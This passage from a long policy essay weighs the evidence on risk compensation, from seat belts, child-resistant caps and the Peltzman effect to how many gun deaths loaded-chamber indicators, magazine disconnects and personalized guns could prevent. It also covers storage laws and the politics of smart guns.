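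Unlike substitution, risk compensation doesn't require anyone to intend harm. A driver who feels safer may go a little faster. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter from a book on traffic safety, quotes a passage from the late 1930s that explains the mechanism with brakes. Better brakes shorten a car's stopping distance, but the driver soon learns the new distance and leaves the same relative margin as before, so the brakes alone don't make driving any safer.

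The economist Sam Peltzman used this idea to challenge government regulation. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he argued that American safety rules had made accidents less harmful to drivers, and that drivers had responded by taking more risks. On this theory, drivers weigh the danger of fast or careless driving against its benefits, such as arriving sooner. If a seat belt makes a crash less likely to kill them, they have less reason to drive slowly and carefully.

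If seat belts make drivers less careful, much of the extra risk falls on people outside the car, such as pedestrians, whom the belts don't protect. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, described Peltzman as concluding that additional deaths among people outside cars offset the effect on occupants. Robertson objected that a number of researchers had found substantial reductions in occupant deaths from seat belts and from the designs that met federal standards. Peltzman had worked from published death totals and their relation to economic and other variables.

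Later economists ran similar analyses and disagreed about the size of the effect:

- Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting in data over time, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it.
- Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.
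- Chirinko and Harper (1992), in *Buckle-Up or Slow-Down*, found that offsetting was important, though they could estimate it only imprecisely. They expected requiring restraints while relaxing speed limits to have only a modest net effect on deaths.

Chirinko and Harper also found that the mathematical form of the equation was a major influence on the result, which helps explain the disagreement. A researcher using national death totals has only one number a year, and in any year people also drive more, roads improve and incomes change. To measure the effect of regulation, the researcher has to estimate how many people would have died without it, and reasonable equations give different estimates. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) observed that most tests had found evidence of offsetting but had relied on such aggregate data. Experiments avoid some of these problems, but a driver in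 a simulator can't be killed and so has little reason to trade safety against speed.

Motor racing gives a clearer view of how individual drivers respond to safety measures, and the response can be large. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, estimated that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. The study found a larger response when it looked only at changes in the chance of dying once an accident had happened, even though drivers can feel a change in their brakes more readily than protection that matters only in a crash.

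Racing drivers have an unusual reason to convert safety into speed because they are paid to go fast, but even they don't always use up the whole gain. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* quotes an account of a 2010 study of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, which found that a compulsory head-and-neck restraint almost eliminated serious driver injuries while accidents per race increased. The drivers took more risks but were still much better off. The same account reports that ordinary motorists with anti-lock brakes tended to follow the car in front more closely. That finding shows a change in behavior but doesn't measure how many additional people it killed.

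Peltzman later called his own study "primitive" in the Chicago Booth Review interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. He said it was ridiculous to regard him as an opponent of seat belts, and that his critics accepted the basic theory but disputed the size of the response. His account of the dispute seems fair. Some offsetting is likely, but the later studies do not support the much stronger claim that ordinary drivers offset the benefit completely.

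### Child-resistant caps and careless parents

In 1972 the US Food and Drug Administration required protective caps on aspirin and certain other drugs. Manufacturers had used safety caps on some children's aspirin since the 1950s. The most popular early design was held on by friction, and children who couldn't open it with their hands used their teeth. Caps that had to be pressed and turned at the same time worked better.

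The economist Kip Viscusi argued in 1984 that the requirement had failed because it made parents less careful with medicines, which he called the "lulling effect". He found no significant effect on the rate of aspirin poisoning and an alarming upward shift in the rate at which children swallowed painkillers in general. Some parents left the caps off because they were hard to open, and others put bottles within reach because they believed the bottles were childproof. A gun owner could make the same mistake with a pistol that has a lock. Viscusi thought the carelessness had also spread to products without protective caps, so the regulation could increase poisonings from bottles it didn't cover.

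Other researchers found that the caps worked. *Effect of Safety Packaging on Aspirin Ingestion by Children* compared reports from before the requirement with reports from two to three years after it. It estimated that the packaging had cut the number of young children swallowing baby aspirin by 45% to 55%, and the number swallowing other aspirin products by 40% to 45%. But at about the same time, manufacturers had begun limiting bottles of children's aspirin to 36 tablets. A smaller bottle left a child less to swallow, which may partly explain why aspirin deaths fell by 63% between 1972 and 1975 while ingestions fell by 41%.

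Estimates of deaths avoided, a line of work associated with Gregory Rodgers of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), were also evidence against Viscusi's view. CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* credits the packaging of aspirin and oral prescription drugs with saving about 700 children since the early 1970s. The commission's staff adjusted for changes in consumption of these medicines and for the general decline in children's accidental deaths, which a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed to the packaging. The estimate comes from the agency that ran the program, though that alone is no reason to think it wrong.

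The CPSC estimate concerns deaths from products that carried the caps, while Viscusi's most worrying evidence concerned ingestions, including some of products without them. Both could be right if the caps prevented aspirin deaths while parents became less careful with other painkillers. But ingestions of other painkillers could also have risen because more homes had them, and it's impossible to tell from the trend alone whether parents became less careful. The evidence that the caps prevented deaths from the drugs they covered is stronger than the evidence that they caused poisonings from other products.

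Considerable harm remained. According to CPSC's *Child Resistant Containers Save Childrens Lives*, 64 children under five died in 1984 after swallowing medicines or household chemicals.

### How much extra risk would cancel the gain?

A device can make each use of a product safer and still leave total harm unchanged, if people respond by using the product more often or less carefully. *Drugs and Drug Policy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that a program that lowers the risk of a given pattern of drug use doesn't guarantee less total harm, because more people may take drugs or take them more often.

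A simple formula shows how large the response has to be. Let *c* be the share of products that carry the device, *e* the share of harm that the device prevents where it is present, and *g* the growth in exposure or risk-taking. Then:

new harm ÷ old harm = (1 + *g*)(1 − *ce*)

Suppose half of all products carry a device (*c* = 0.5) that prevents 60% of the harm (*e* = 0.6). If behavior doesn't change, harm falls by *ce* = 30%, to 70% of its old level. If risk-taking grows by 20% (*g* = 0.2), harm is 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 of its old level, and the device loses almost half its benefit. The benefit disappears entirely when *g* = *ce*/(1 − *ce*), which in this example is 0.3/0.7, or about 43%.

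The benefit of a weak or rare device is much easier to cancel. If only a tenth of products carried this device, risk-taking would have to grow by just over 6% to cancel the benefit, compared with 150% if every product carried it.

The formula assumes that harm rises in proportion to exposure, that the device works as well for reckless users as for careful ones, and that products with the device would otherwise have been as dangerous as those without it. The last assumption often fails. If cautious people are the first to buy a safer product, the device goes to those with the least harm to prevent, and the true benefit is smaller than *ce*. The formula also leaves out any effect the device has on support for deeper reform.

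Its most important assumption is that everybody takes more risk, including people whose products have no device. That fits the parents Viscusi studied, who became careless with all their medicines. It fits the drivers Peltzman studied less well, since a driver in an old car without a belt has no reason to feel safer. If only protected users respond, harm changes by the factor (1 − *c*) + *c*(1 + *g*)(1 − *e*), and in the same example their risk-taking would have to grow by 150% to cancel the gain. This version still leaves out harm that the device cannot reduce, such as harm to pedestrians, which grows with the driver's risk-taking.

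Including the return rate *r* accounts for substitution and changes the factor to (1 + *g*)(1 − *ce*(1 − *r*)). If *r* is 20%, close to the British gas figure for 1964 to 1974, the break-even point in the example drops from 43% to about 32%.

The change to household gas eventually reached every home on the network and cut gas suicides by almost 98% between 1964 and 1974. The number of people trying that method would have had to grow about fortyfold to restore the old toll, so only a switch to other methods could realistically have undone the benefit. In Japan, by contrast, Lim and colleagues report that a 1975 rule on car exhaust reduced the carbon monoxide only partly and left the exhaust lethal. Car ownership grew, and by 1981 the rate of exhaust suicide had roughly doubled.

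### Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules

The formula is useful once someone knows how well a device works, but policymakers usually have to choose which technologies to fund before then. Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, and the economist Richard Nelson offered three rules for that choice in *Nature* in 2008. They began by contrasting vaccination with teaching children to read. As ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* recounts, researchers have studied both extensively, but only vaccination has a technology that works reliably almost everywhere.

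1. The technology must largely embody the cause-effect relationship that connects the problem to the solution. A vaccine contains nearly everything needed to prevent the disease, so it works even in what Sarewitz and Nelson called a "notoriously dysfunctional" health system. A reading method depends on the teacher, the school and the child.
2. People must be able to judge the effects by relatively clear and uncontroversial criteria. If the benefit is obvious, parents, doctors, insurers and regulators can cooperate without agreeing about much else.
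3. Research is most likely to make a decisive contribution when it improves a standardized technical core that already exists. Vaccines had such a core two centuries ago, before anyone understood why they worked.

Sarewitz and Nelson said that when a problem fails these tests, governments should present research on it as a long-term exploration with a significant chance of failure, rather than promise a quick solution. Sarewitz later warned against expecting many successes like vaccination in *The Vaccine Exception*, a 2021 essay in Issues in Science and Technology. He called vaccines "an exception, not an exemplar" and contrasted them with masks, whose benefit depends on the material, the fit, the setting and how close people stand.

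The gas change embodies cause and effect almost as fully as a vaccine does, because carbon monoxide was what killed people and the new gas didn't contain it. But this is true only if the problem is defined as suicide by gas rather than suicide in general, since the change dealt with one means among several and left the causes of despair alone. The rule therefore gives a different answer depending on how broadly one states the problem, which is what critics of technological fixes complain about. Seat belts and air bags embody the link between a crash and an injury to the person inside, but not the link between careless driving and a crash. A child-resistant cap works only if someone closes it, so like a mask it depends on the user's behavior.

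The gas case again had clear criteria for success. Nobody disputed that gas deaths had collapsed, and the argument was over what happened to deaths by other methods. The criteria were less clear for cars. Governments counted road deaths carefully, but the count wasn't enough to settle whether the rules worked, because economists spent decades disagreeing about how many people would have died without them. The aspirin case had the same problem.

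All three cases had a technical core to build on. Gas engineers could change the supply at its source, car makers could test and refine a belt or a bumper, and packaging designers could replace a cap that children opened with their teeth. This may be why the devices kept improving while researchers argued about their effects.

Car safety devices and caps each fell short on at least one rule but still saved lives, according to the better evidence. This supports the argument by Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for a technology to advance. Their example is Alessandro Volta's battery, which came from chance experimental results with no body of theory or standard technique behind it. They recommend using the rules to screen out unpromising routes, with experts scoring how far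 each technology meets each rule.

A safety device that meets every criterion for a good technical fix may still fail to reduce harm, because people may behave differently once they have it. Between 1963 and 1973, changes to Formula One cars acted directly on the cause of death by making crashes more survivable. The cars' technology was highly developed, and deaths and injuries were easy to count. But according to one estimate for those years, drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and the number of casualties stayed the same.

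## How many gun deaths could safety devices prevent?

Each gun safety device blocks one kind of mistake or misuse, so the number of deaths it could prevent depends on how many that mistake or misuse causes. Two groups of American researchers reviewed files on accidental shootings. One concluded that devices could have prevented about a third of the deaths, and the other put the figure at 44%. But accidents account for only about 1% of American gun deaths, and the devices' effect on the rest is much harder to estimate.

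### What each device blocks

A loaded-chamber indicator shows that a pistol is loaded but does not stop it from firing. California requires indicators on new pistol models. According to a court declaration by a state official, Gonzalez (2023), the indicator must be readily visible, carry explanatory words or graphics, and show from the pistol itself whether a cartridge is in the chamber. A bare red dot like the one on the Beretta that killed Kenzo Dix would not qualify.

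A magazine disconnect works automatically. NBC News' *A simple device could help curb accidental gun deaths* explains that ejecting the magazine moves a small metal piece, which keeps two parts of the firing mechanism from connecting. The gun designer John Browning patented a pistol with such a device in 1911 because people were pulling the trigger when they thought they had removed every cartridge.

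A child-resistant trigger takes more strength or understanding to work than a small child has. Locks can also stop older people from firing a gun. A trigger lock clamps over the trigger, a cable lock runs through the mechanism, and a lock box encloses the whole gun. *Technologies of Violence* notes that federal law makes licensed dealers supply a storage device with every handgun they sell, but the owner still has to use it every time. A personalized gun has a built-in lock and recognizes its authorized user, for instance by a fingerprint or a radio signal from a ring.

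| Device | What it blocks | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded-chamber indicator | Firing a gun in the belief that it is empty | Anyone who doesn't look, doesn't understand, or means to fire |
| Magazine disconnect | Firing the round left behind after the magazine comes out | Any shot with the magazine in, and any shot from a revolver, which has no magazine |
| Child-resistant trigger | A shot by a child under about six | Older children and adults |
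| Lock or lock box | Use by anyone without the key or code | The owner, and anyone who finds the key |
| Personalized gun | Use by anyone the owner hasn't authorized | Whatever an authorized user does, by accident or on purpose |

### Two reviews of case files

The US General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, made the first count in *Accidental Shootings* (1991). It considered two devices, a child-resistant trigger that engages automatically and a loaded-chamber indicator. Its staff picked 110 counties and cities at random, asked coroners and medical examiners for the file on every accidental gun death in 1988 and 1989, and ended up with a sample of 107 deaths.

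They counted a death as preventable by the trigger if the shooter was under six, the youngest cutoff any of their experts proposed. They counted it as preventable by an indicator if the file held evidence that the shooter believed the gun was empty. Such evidence included emptying the gun but missing the round in the chamber, pulling the trigger several times without firing a shot, or leaving the gun in storage for more than a month.

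| GAO's finding | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Preventable by a child-resistant trigger | 9 | 8% |
| Preventable by an indicator | 25 | 23% |
| Preventable by neither | 52 | 49% |
| Not enough information | 21 | 20% |

In one of the 25 indicator cases, a 15-year-old boy took a .22 pistol from his father's nightstand, removed the magazine and playfully pointed the gun at his 11-year-old sister. The gun fired the round left in the chamber and killed her. A magazine disconnect, which GAO did not study, would have blocked that shot even if he never checked whether the gun was loaded. The deaths that neither of the two devices GAO studied could have prevented included that of a passenger in a pickup truck, who was shot when a hunter jumped into the back and his rifle knocked against the truck bed.

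Based on a projection from the sample, the two devices would have prevented 458 (give or take 89) of the 1,501 accidental gun deaths nationwide in 1988. If an indicator would also have helped in all 21 unclear cases, the preventable share of the sample would rise from 32% to 51%.

GAO also found clear violations of good gun-handling practice in 90 of the 107 cases. The gun industry's trade group makes much the same point today, telling NBC News that owners should store their guns properly and learn how they work. But GAO noted that many of the people who fired the fatal shots did not own the gun, so training for owners would not have reached them.

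Vernick, O'Brien and colleagues (2003), in *Unintentional and undetermined firearm related deaths*, did the same analysis for a different set of devices, using 117 deaths from Maryland and Milwaukee between 1991 and 1998. In some of these, officials could not establish whether the shooting was intentional. The researchers judged that a personalized gun would have prevented 43 deaths (37%), an indicator 23 (20%) and a magazine disconnect 5 (4%), and that at least one of the three would have prevented 52 (44%).

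These figures overlap because more than one device could have prevented some of the deaths. Personalization alone could have prevented 43 of the 52, so adding an indicator and a disconnect to every personalized gun would have saved only nine more people. Deaths involving children were 3.3 times as likely as others to be preventable. Deaths involving handguns were 8.1 times as likely to be preventable as those involving other guns, but the confidence interval is wide (1.2 to 53.5) because only 22 of the deaths did not involve a handgun.

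The 4% for the magazine disconnect looks low for a device with such a simple purpose. One reason is that most privately owned handguns at the time were revolvers. NBC News later counted at least 277 deaths since 2000, including 42 in 2021, in which the shooter thought that removing the magazine had emptied the gun. It called the total a likely undercount. Forty-two deaths would be about 9% of the accidental gun deaths in a recent year, or 5% counting deaths of undetermined intent, as Vernick and colleagues did. The 4% figure is therefore not far off, though it may now be somewhat low.

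### What the files cannot show

Both studies estimate a preventable share, the fraction of deaths a device could have stopped if every gun had one and it worked. Neither study observed anyone using the device. Under GAO's rule, Kenzo Dix's death would count as preventable by an indicator because the boy who shot him believed the pistol was empty, even though that pistol had an indicator.

The same doubt applies to some of GAO's cases. In front of two friends, a 17-year-old pointed a handgun he believed was empty at himself and pulled the trigger. When nothing happened, he pulled it again, and the gun fired. An indicator might have stopped him, but only if he was inclined to check it. A coder can be much more confident that a disconnect or a child-resistant trigger would have prevented a death, because these devices work regardless of what the person is thinking.

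Files on past deaths also contain no record of the deaths a device might cause. Someone might die because a homeowner's gun failed to fire at an intruder, or because a family bought its first gun when the new design seemed safe. A coder who looks at one gun can't tell whether the child would have found a second gun in the same closet. And GAO assumed that nothing else would change, but owners who trust a device might well store their guns differently.

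### An estimate for 2024

Gramlich (2026), in *What the data says about gun deaths in the U.S.*, gives the latest national counts.

| Type of gun death, 2024 | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 27,593 | 62% |
| Homicide | 15,364 | 35% |
| Involving law enforcement | 636 | 1% |
| Accident | 450 | 1% |
| Undetermined intent | 404 | 1% |
| Total | 44,447 | |

The 44% found by Vernick and colleagues applies to accidents and undetermined deaths:

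0.44 × (450 + 404) ≈ 376 deaths a year

That is 0.85% of all gun deaths. Personalization alone would prevent about 316 of these deaths, a loaded-chamber indicator 171, and a magazine disconnect 34. These figures again overlap, because more than one device could prevent some of the deaths.

The pattern of accidents has not changed much since the 1990s, so we can reasonably apply a share from that period to 2024. In the 2022 data in *Surveillance for Violent Deaths*, a federal report, 20.0% of accidental gun deaths with known circumstances involved a mistaken belief of the kind an indicator is meant to correct, the same as the indicator's share in the 2003 study. Handguns made up about 81% of the guns whose type was known, which also matches that study.

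The undetermined deaths are a weaker part of the calculation. They now make up almost half of the 854, but were probably closer to a fifth around 2000. Vernick and colleagues' national projection implies a base of about 1,000 deaths that year, and a speaker quoted in *Owner-Authorized Handguns*, the National Academies' record of a workshop on personalized guns, put accidental gun deaths in 1999 at 824. Many of today's undetermined deaths may be suicides or homicides. If no device could have prevented any of the undetermined deaths, the estimate drops to 198.

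Accidental gun deaths have fallen by 1,051 a year since 1988, more than twice the 458 that GAO expected from putting its two devices on every gun. Personalized guns can't have caused this, because hardly anyone owns one, though some popular pistols, including Glocks, do have an indicator. GAO suggested that safety training, more careful storage and better trauma care had contributed to an earlier part of the decline. Changes in how coroners classify deaths may also account for some of it. There are now far fewer deaths for these devices to prevent.

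### Teenagers' suicides and stolen guns

The estimate of 376 excludes suicides, a large omission for adolescents. *Firearm Deaths among Youth in the United States, 2007–2016* cites a national total of 20,045 gun deaths among young people over those ten years. Of these, 32% were suicides and 5% were accidents, or about 640 suicides and 100 accidents a year. According to *Youth Suicide and Preceding Mental Health Diagnosis*, more than 75% of the guns used in youth suicides belong to a family member. If personalization kept young people from firing any of those guns, it would block about 480 gun suicides a year.

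Some of those adolescents would attempt suicide by another method, but many would survive. *Carrying Firearms and Suicide Risk Among Adolescents* reports that suicide attempts with guns are fatal more than 90% of the time, and attempts with drugs less than 3% of the time. Other methods, such as hanging, are much deadlier than drugs. With a return rate of 20% to 40%, roughly what the British gas figures suggested for England and Wales, personalization would prevent about 290 to 385 of these suicides a year. Adding them to the 376 gives a total of 660 to 760, or at most 1.7% of gun deaths in 2024.

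Even that is optimistic. Tom Diaz, an analyst at the Violence Policy Center, a gun-control group, told the National Academies workshop that many American teenagers have guns of their own, often from their parents, and would be authorized users. Evidence about ordinary locks also suggests that some teenagers would get around the device. Miller, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Firearm Storage and Firearm Suicide*, studied people who died by suicide in 1993 and had lived in a home with guns. Among those aged 15 to 20 whose storage arrangements were known, 43 shot themselves. Of these, 26 had lived in homes with an unlocked gun and 17 in homes where every gun was locked. All seven who died by another method had lived in homes where every gun was locked. The difference suggests that locks help, although the numbers are tiny. A personalized gun has no key for a teenager to find, but if it works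 by a ring, a teenager could find the ring.

An independent estimate is slightly lower. *Study protocol for a type III hybrid effectiveness-implementation trial* cites a simulation in which a modest increase in safer storage prevented up to 32% of youth gun deaths from suicide and accident. At the yearly numbers above, that would be about 240 deaths.

Miller and colleagues found no sign that locking up guns keeps adults from shooting themselves. Adults who shot themselves were about as likely as those who used other methods to have lived in a home with every gun locked (odds ratio 1.15, 95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.95). The likely reason is that adults have the keys. A personalized gun has the same weakness, since it is built to fire for its owner.

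Stolen guns could matter more than anything else in the calculation, but nobody knows by how much. Philip Cook, a Duke University professor who studies gun violence, told the workshop that thieves take at least 500,000 guns a year from American homes. About 10% of prisoners who had a gun when arrested had stolen it themselves. Killers may differ from prisoners in general, but if the same share applied to gun homicides, 1,536 of the killings in 2024 involved a gun the killer had stolen. If personalization made those guns useless, it would save more lives than it would by preventing accidents, provided that fewer than about three-quarters of the killers would have found another gun. Wright's argument that demand creates its own supply implies that nearly all of them would have found one, but no study has tested that with personalized guns.

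The answer also depends on the design. Cook and Leitzel (2002), in *"Smart" Guns*, describe personalization as a technological fix for the secondhand gun market and argue that its effect would depend on how costly it is to transfer the "key". If the key is a ring, a seller can hand it over with the gun, but if changing the authorized user takes special equipment, a stolen gun is worth far less. Lois Mock of the Justice Department pointed out at the workshop that once new guns stopped working for thieves, the 70 million ordinary handguns already in private hands would become more valuable to criminals, and burglars would have more reason to look for them.

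### The 1998 case against smart guns

Some of the harshest criticism of personalized guns came from people who wanted stricter gun control. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Smart’ Guns Are a Dumb Idea*, a 1998 opinion article, argued first that the technology would not prevent most gun deaths, because people can shoot themselves with their own personalized guns and most homicides are between people who know each other. It added that even in accidents, victims are often holding their own guns. The 2024 death count supports the objection about suicide. The point about homicide is weaker, because a killer who knows the victim may still be using someone else's gun.

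Its next objection was that owners would keep their old guns. A survey had found that 74% of gun owners had two or more, so people who bought a personalized pistol would often still have an ordinary gun. GAO had already noted that about 4 million new guns a year were being added to some 200 million old ones. At that pace, if nobody threw a gun away, only 17% of guns would carry a new device after ten years. If the guns in accidents were a random sample, the estimate of 376 preventable deaths would fall to about 63. Cook replied to this kind of argument that newer handguns are greatly overrepresented in crime, so a device might reach criminals' guns fairly quickly. That would help with homicide but do little to prevent accidents with older guns, such as when a child finds a grandfather's revolver.

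The article's most damaging claim was that smart guns would increase gun sales. In a 1997 survey, 35% of people who said they were unlikely to buy a gun said they would consider a personalized one. Owners who replaced an old revolver would often get a larger-caliber pistol that held more rounds.

Many people who would consider buying a personalized gun may never buy one, but even a small rise in ownership could cancel the device's benefit. By the break-even formula, a device that cuts gun deaths by 0.85% saves no lives overall if ownership rises by about 0.9% and deaths rise in proportion. That probably overstates the danger, since people who buy a gun for its safety features may be more careful than the average owner, and a second gun adds less risk than a first. But personalization doesn't prevent an owner's suicide. If extra ownership raised only suicides, and in proportion, a 1.4% increase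 in ownership would still cancel the 376 lives saved.

The article wanted the government to hold guns to the same safety standards as other consumer products, and predicted that handguns would then "likely be banned, not 'personalized.'" Diaz made a similar argument at the workshop, comparing smart guns to filter-tip cigarettes, which reassured smokers and kept them smoking. He said that his organization, the Violence Policy Center, thought smart guns "a dumb idea". The group has since softened its opposition. Its *“Smart” Guns* states that it currently has no position on personalized guns, though it wants any discussion to realistically assess what they can achieve and what risks they bring.

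### The reply, and competing risks

Supporters of the devices point to deaths that the critics leave out. Diaz had dismissed the problem among children by noting that only 158 of the accidental gun deaths in 1999 were of people under 18. Cook's figures for the same year included 1,100 gun suicides by people under 20. Giffords Law Center's *Securing a Safer Future* (2018), an advocacy leaflet, went much further, saying that gun safety technology could reduce the 21,000 gun suicides a year. But that number is the total, and most of those who died were adults who could have fired their own guns even with the technology.

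Death counts also leave out people who were wounded. In ten cities whose police kept usable records, GAO counted 527 people injured and 5 killed in accidental shootings. The ratio of about 105 to 1 is uncertain, since five more deaths would have halved it, but the devices would clearly prevent many more injuries than deaths.

Preventing even a small share of deaths can be worthwhile if it is cheap. Cook mentioned $30 as a possible addition to the price of a gun. At that price, fitting all 70 million handguns would cost $2.1 billion. If the devices saved 376 people a year for 20 years, the cost would be about $280,000 per life, which is very little by the standards of public safety. But for about half of the preventable deaths in Vernick and colleagues' sample, only personalization would have worked, and Paul Blackman of the National Rifle Association told the workshop that any serious version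 of it could double or triple the price of a handgun. He had an interest in saying so, but $30 does seem low for adding a fingerprint reader to a gun.

Cook was also frank about what he called competing risks, meaning new dangers that a safety technology brings with it, as air bags did. He named three:

- People who would otherwise have stayed away from guns might buy one, so that ownership rises.
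- Owners might feel so sure of the device that they keep the gun loaded and out of its safe.
- The lock might fail when the owner needs to fire at an attacker.

Opponents on both sides of the gun debate took up the second of these. Blackman worried that children used to personalized guns might play with an ordinary one, thinking that all guns were now safe. *Smart Guns/Foolish Legislators*, a gun-rights article, raised the question of how a hypothetical mix of 20 million smart guns and 250 million old ones would affect people's safety habits. The worry is reasonable and similar to Viscusi's claim about parents and medicine bottles. Nobody has been able to measure the effect for personalized guns because so few people have owned one.

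The third risk is just as hard to quantify. Charles Moose, then a Maryland police chief, said that he and his colleagues would keep their existing weapons unless a smart gun proved absolutely reliable. Mock noted that estimates of how often Americans use guns in self-defense run from under 100,000 to several million a year. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 can therefore look trivial or disastrous, depending on which estimate one uses.

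Cook did not think these risks settled the matter. He observed that critics have always told reformers that their proposals are futile, will backfire, or threaten some valued right, yet past reforms worked on balance. This argument is too general to prove anything about guns. More usefully, he suggested that a government could start by requiring personalized guns for certain groups, such as security guards, and see what happens, since the result depends on the regulations as well as the design.

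### Do storage laws do better?

A state can also try to prevent many of the same deaths by changing what owners do. Child-access prevention laws hold gun owners legally responsible if a minor gets hold of a gun they failed to secure. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) states that by 2020 its researchers had found "supportive" evidence, their highest grade, that these laws reduce both intentional and accidental gun injuries and deaths among children. RAND kept that grade in its 2026 edition, which covers 207 studies of gun policy. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) adds that the evidence is strongest for laws that penalize negligent storage itself.

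A high grade means confidence that the laws do some good, but it doesn't measure how much. Schell, Smart and colleagues (2024), in *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, modeled state death rates from 1979 to 2019 and estimated that child-access laws cut all gun deaths by 6%, with an 80% credible interval from 2% to 9%. Six percent of the 2024 total would be nearly 2,700 deaths, seven times the estimate for devices. But that is the difference between every state having such a law and no state having one, and 35 states already had one by the start of 2025.

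There is also reason to doubt the size of the effect. In *The effect of child access prevention laws on adolescent suicide*, MacAllister, Miller and Swanson (2025) reexamined an earlier study in which the laws were associated with a 13% drop in adolescent gun suicides, a 9% drop in adolescent suicides by other methods, and a 6% drop in adult gun suicides. Keeping guns from children has no obvious way of causing either of the last two drops. MacAllister and colleagues inferred that something else was reducing suicides in those states, and corrected for it.

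The correction divides one rate ratio by another. Adolescent gun suicides were at 0.87 of their expected level and other adolescent suicides at 0.913. Since 0.87/0.913 is about 0.95, the law's own effect would be a drop of only 5%. Using adult gun suicides for the comparison instead gives a drop of 8%. Both confidence intervals include no effect. The method would overcorrect if preventing gun suicides also prevented some imitative suicides by other means, but the authors thought any such effect should be much smaller than the effect on gun suicides.

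MacAllister and colleagues cite research in which about half of gun owners did not know whether their state had a gun-storage law, and owners in states with one were no more likely to secure their guns. Even in homes where every gun was locked, nearly a quarter of adolescents could get a loaded one in under five minutes.

A newer survey is slightly more favorable to the strictest laws. *Child access prevention laws and firearm storage in the US* (Oliphant, Degli Esposti and colleagues, 2026) analyzed answers from 2,264 gun owners, nearly a third of whom kept at least one gun loaded and unlocked. After adjustment for other differences between owners, living in a state with any child-access law made no clear difference, but owners in the states with the most stringent laws were less likely to store a gun that way. The laws were associated with safer storage only in the least socially vulnerable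 counties. Link and Phelan's theory would predict this pattern for a measure that depends on people having the knowledge and means to comply. A survey taken at one time can't show whether the laws changed anyone's habits, since states with careful owners may also be more willing to pass strict laws.

GAO's *Personal Firearms* (2017) reports that one industry program had distributed 37 million free safety kits, each with a lock. Studies of such giveaways found that people stored their guns more safely afterward, but this evidence came mostly from the owners' own reports. GAO wrote that it was unclear how many injuries and deaths safe storage could prevent.

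The evidence for storage laws is better than the evidence for devices in one respect. Researchers have compared real states with and without the laws, while the case for personalized guns still rests on judging from old case files which deaths they would have prevented. This does not mean the laws save more lives, since a self-locking trigger would protect a toddler even if the gun's owner had never heard of the law.

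### The number of guns

Critics who see gun ownership as the root cause regard storage laws, too, as treating a symptom. *Seeing the similarities*, a 2026 article on harmful products and suicide, objects that safe-storage measures take guns in homes as given, put the burden on families, and suit the firearm industry.

The strongest figure on their side comes from RAND (2026), which found that household gun ownership is associated with 60% of the variation in suicide rates between states, more than any other factor it examined. A state's rate of household gun ownership therefore predicts much of how far its suicide rate lies above or below the average, but this does not mean that guns cause 60% of suicides or that removing them would prevent that many. States with many guns differ from the rest in other ways too, and RAND points out that Alaska and Colorado have considerably higher suicide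 rates than other states with similar ownership.

Studies of individuals make a causal reading more plausible. Miller and colleagues cite consistent findings that people who live with a gun are more likely to die by gun suicide and no less likely to die by other methods of suicide. They conclude that reducing access to guns is a better way to prevent suicide among adults in these homes than changing how the guns are stored. A personalized gun would not reduce access for most of these adults, because the person at risk is an authorized user.

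## Why have safer gun designs spread so slowly?

Alvin Weinberg hoped that a device would let a society get around a social problem. Guns are a hard test of that hope. The magazine disconnect is more than a century old, and engineers have been working on personalized guns since the 1990s, yet most American pistols still come without a disconnect and hardly anyone owns a personalized gun. Weinberg conceded that putting a fix into effect takes social action, and for guns this has meant half a century of fights in Congress, state legislatures, courts and gun shops.

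### The exemption and the boycott

When Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1972, it left guns and ammunition out of the products the agency could regulate. A campaign group then petitioned the commission to ban handgun ammunition as a hazardous substance, and in 1976 Congress ruled that out too. The commission therefore can't require a loaded-chamber indicator on a pistol, though it can act against a dangerous toy gun. Cars have had federal safety standards since the 1960s, but advocates of safer pistols had to persuade manufacturers, state legislatures or juries.

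By the late 1990s about thirty cities and counties were suing the gun industry. In March 2000 Smith & Wesson, one of the country's biggest handgun makers, broke with the rest of the industry and signed an agreement with the Clinton administration. The company promised an external lock with every handgun, built-in locks within two years, and personalized technology in new models within three. It also promised to sell only through dealers who accepted stricter sales rules. In return, the federal government and a number of cities agreed either to drop their suits against the company or not to file any.

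The NRA accused Smith & Wesson of surrendering. Gun-rights groups argued that the government was using the cost of litigation to impose rules that Congress had declined to pass, and many customers and dealers stopped buying the company's guns. Its British owner, Tomkins, had paid more than $110 million for the company in 1987 and sold it in 2001 for $15 million to a small firm that made gun locks. The Bush administration never enforced the agreement.

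No other big manufacturer signed, and the boycott gave them a clear reason not to. But the boycott is poor evidence that gun owners reject safety devices themselves, because the agreement also included sales rules that dealers had their own reasons to dislike. Smith & Wesson built locks into most of its revolvers for years afterward.

### New Jersey's law and the limit on lawsuits

New Jersey tried to create a market for personalized guns by law. Two state legislators, Richard Codey and Loretta Weinberg, wrote the Childproof Handgun Law of 2002. According to MPR News' *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide*, 30 months after a personalized handgun became available anywhere in the United States, New Jersey's shops would be allowed to sell only personalized handguns. Giffords, a gun-control organization, says instead that the 30 months began only after the state attorney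 general had approved a gun that met the state's standards.

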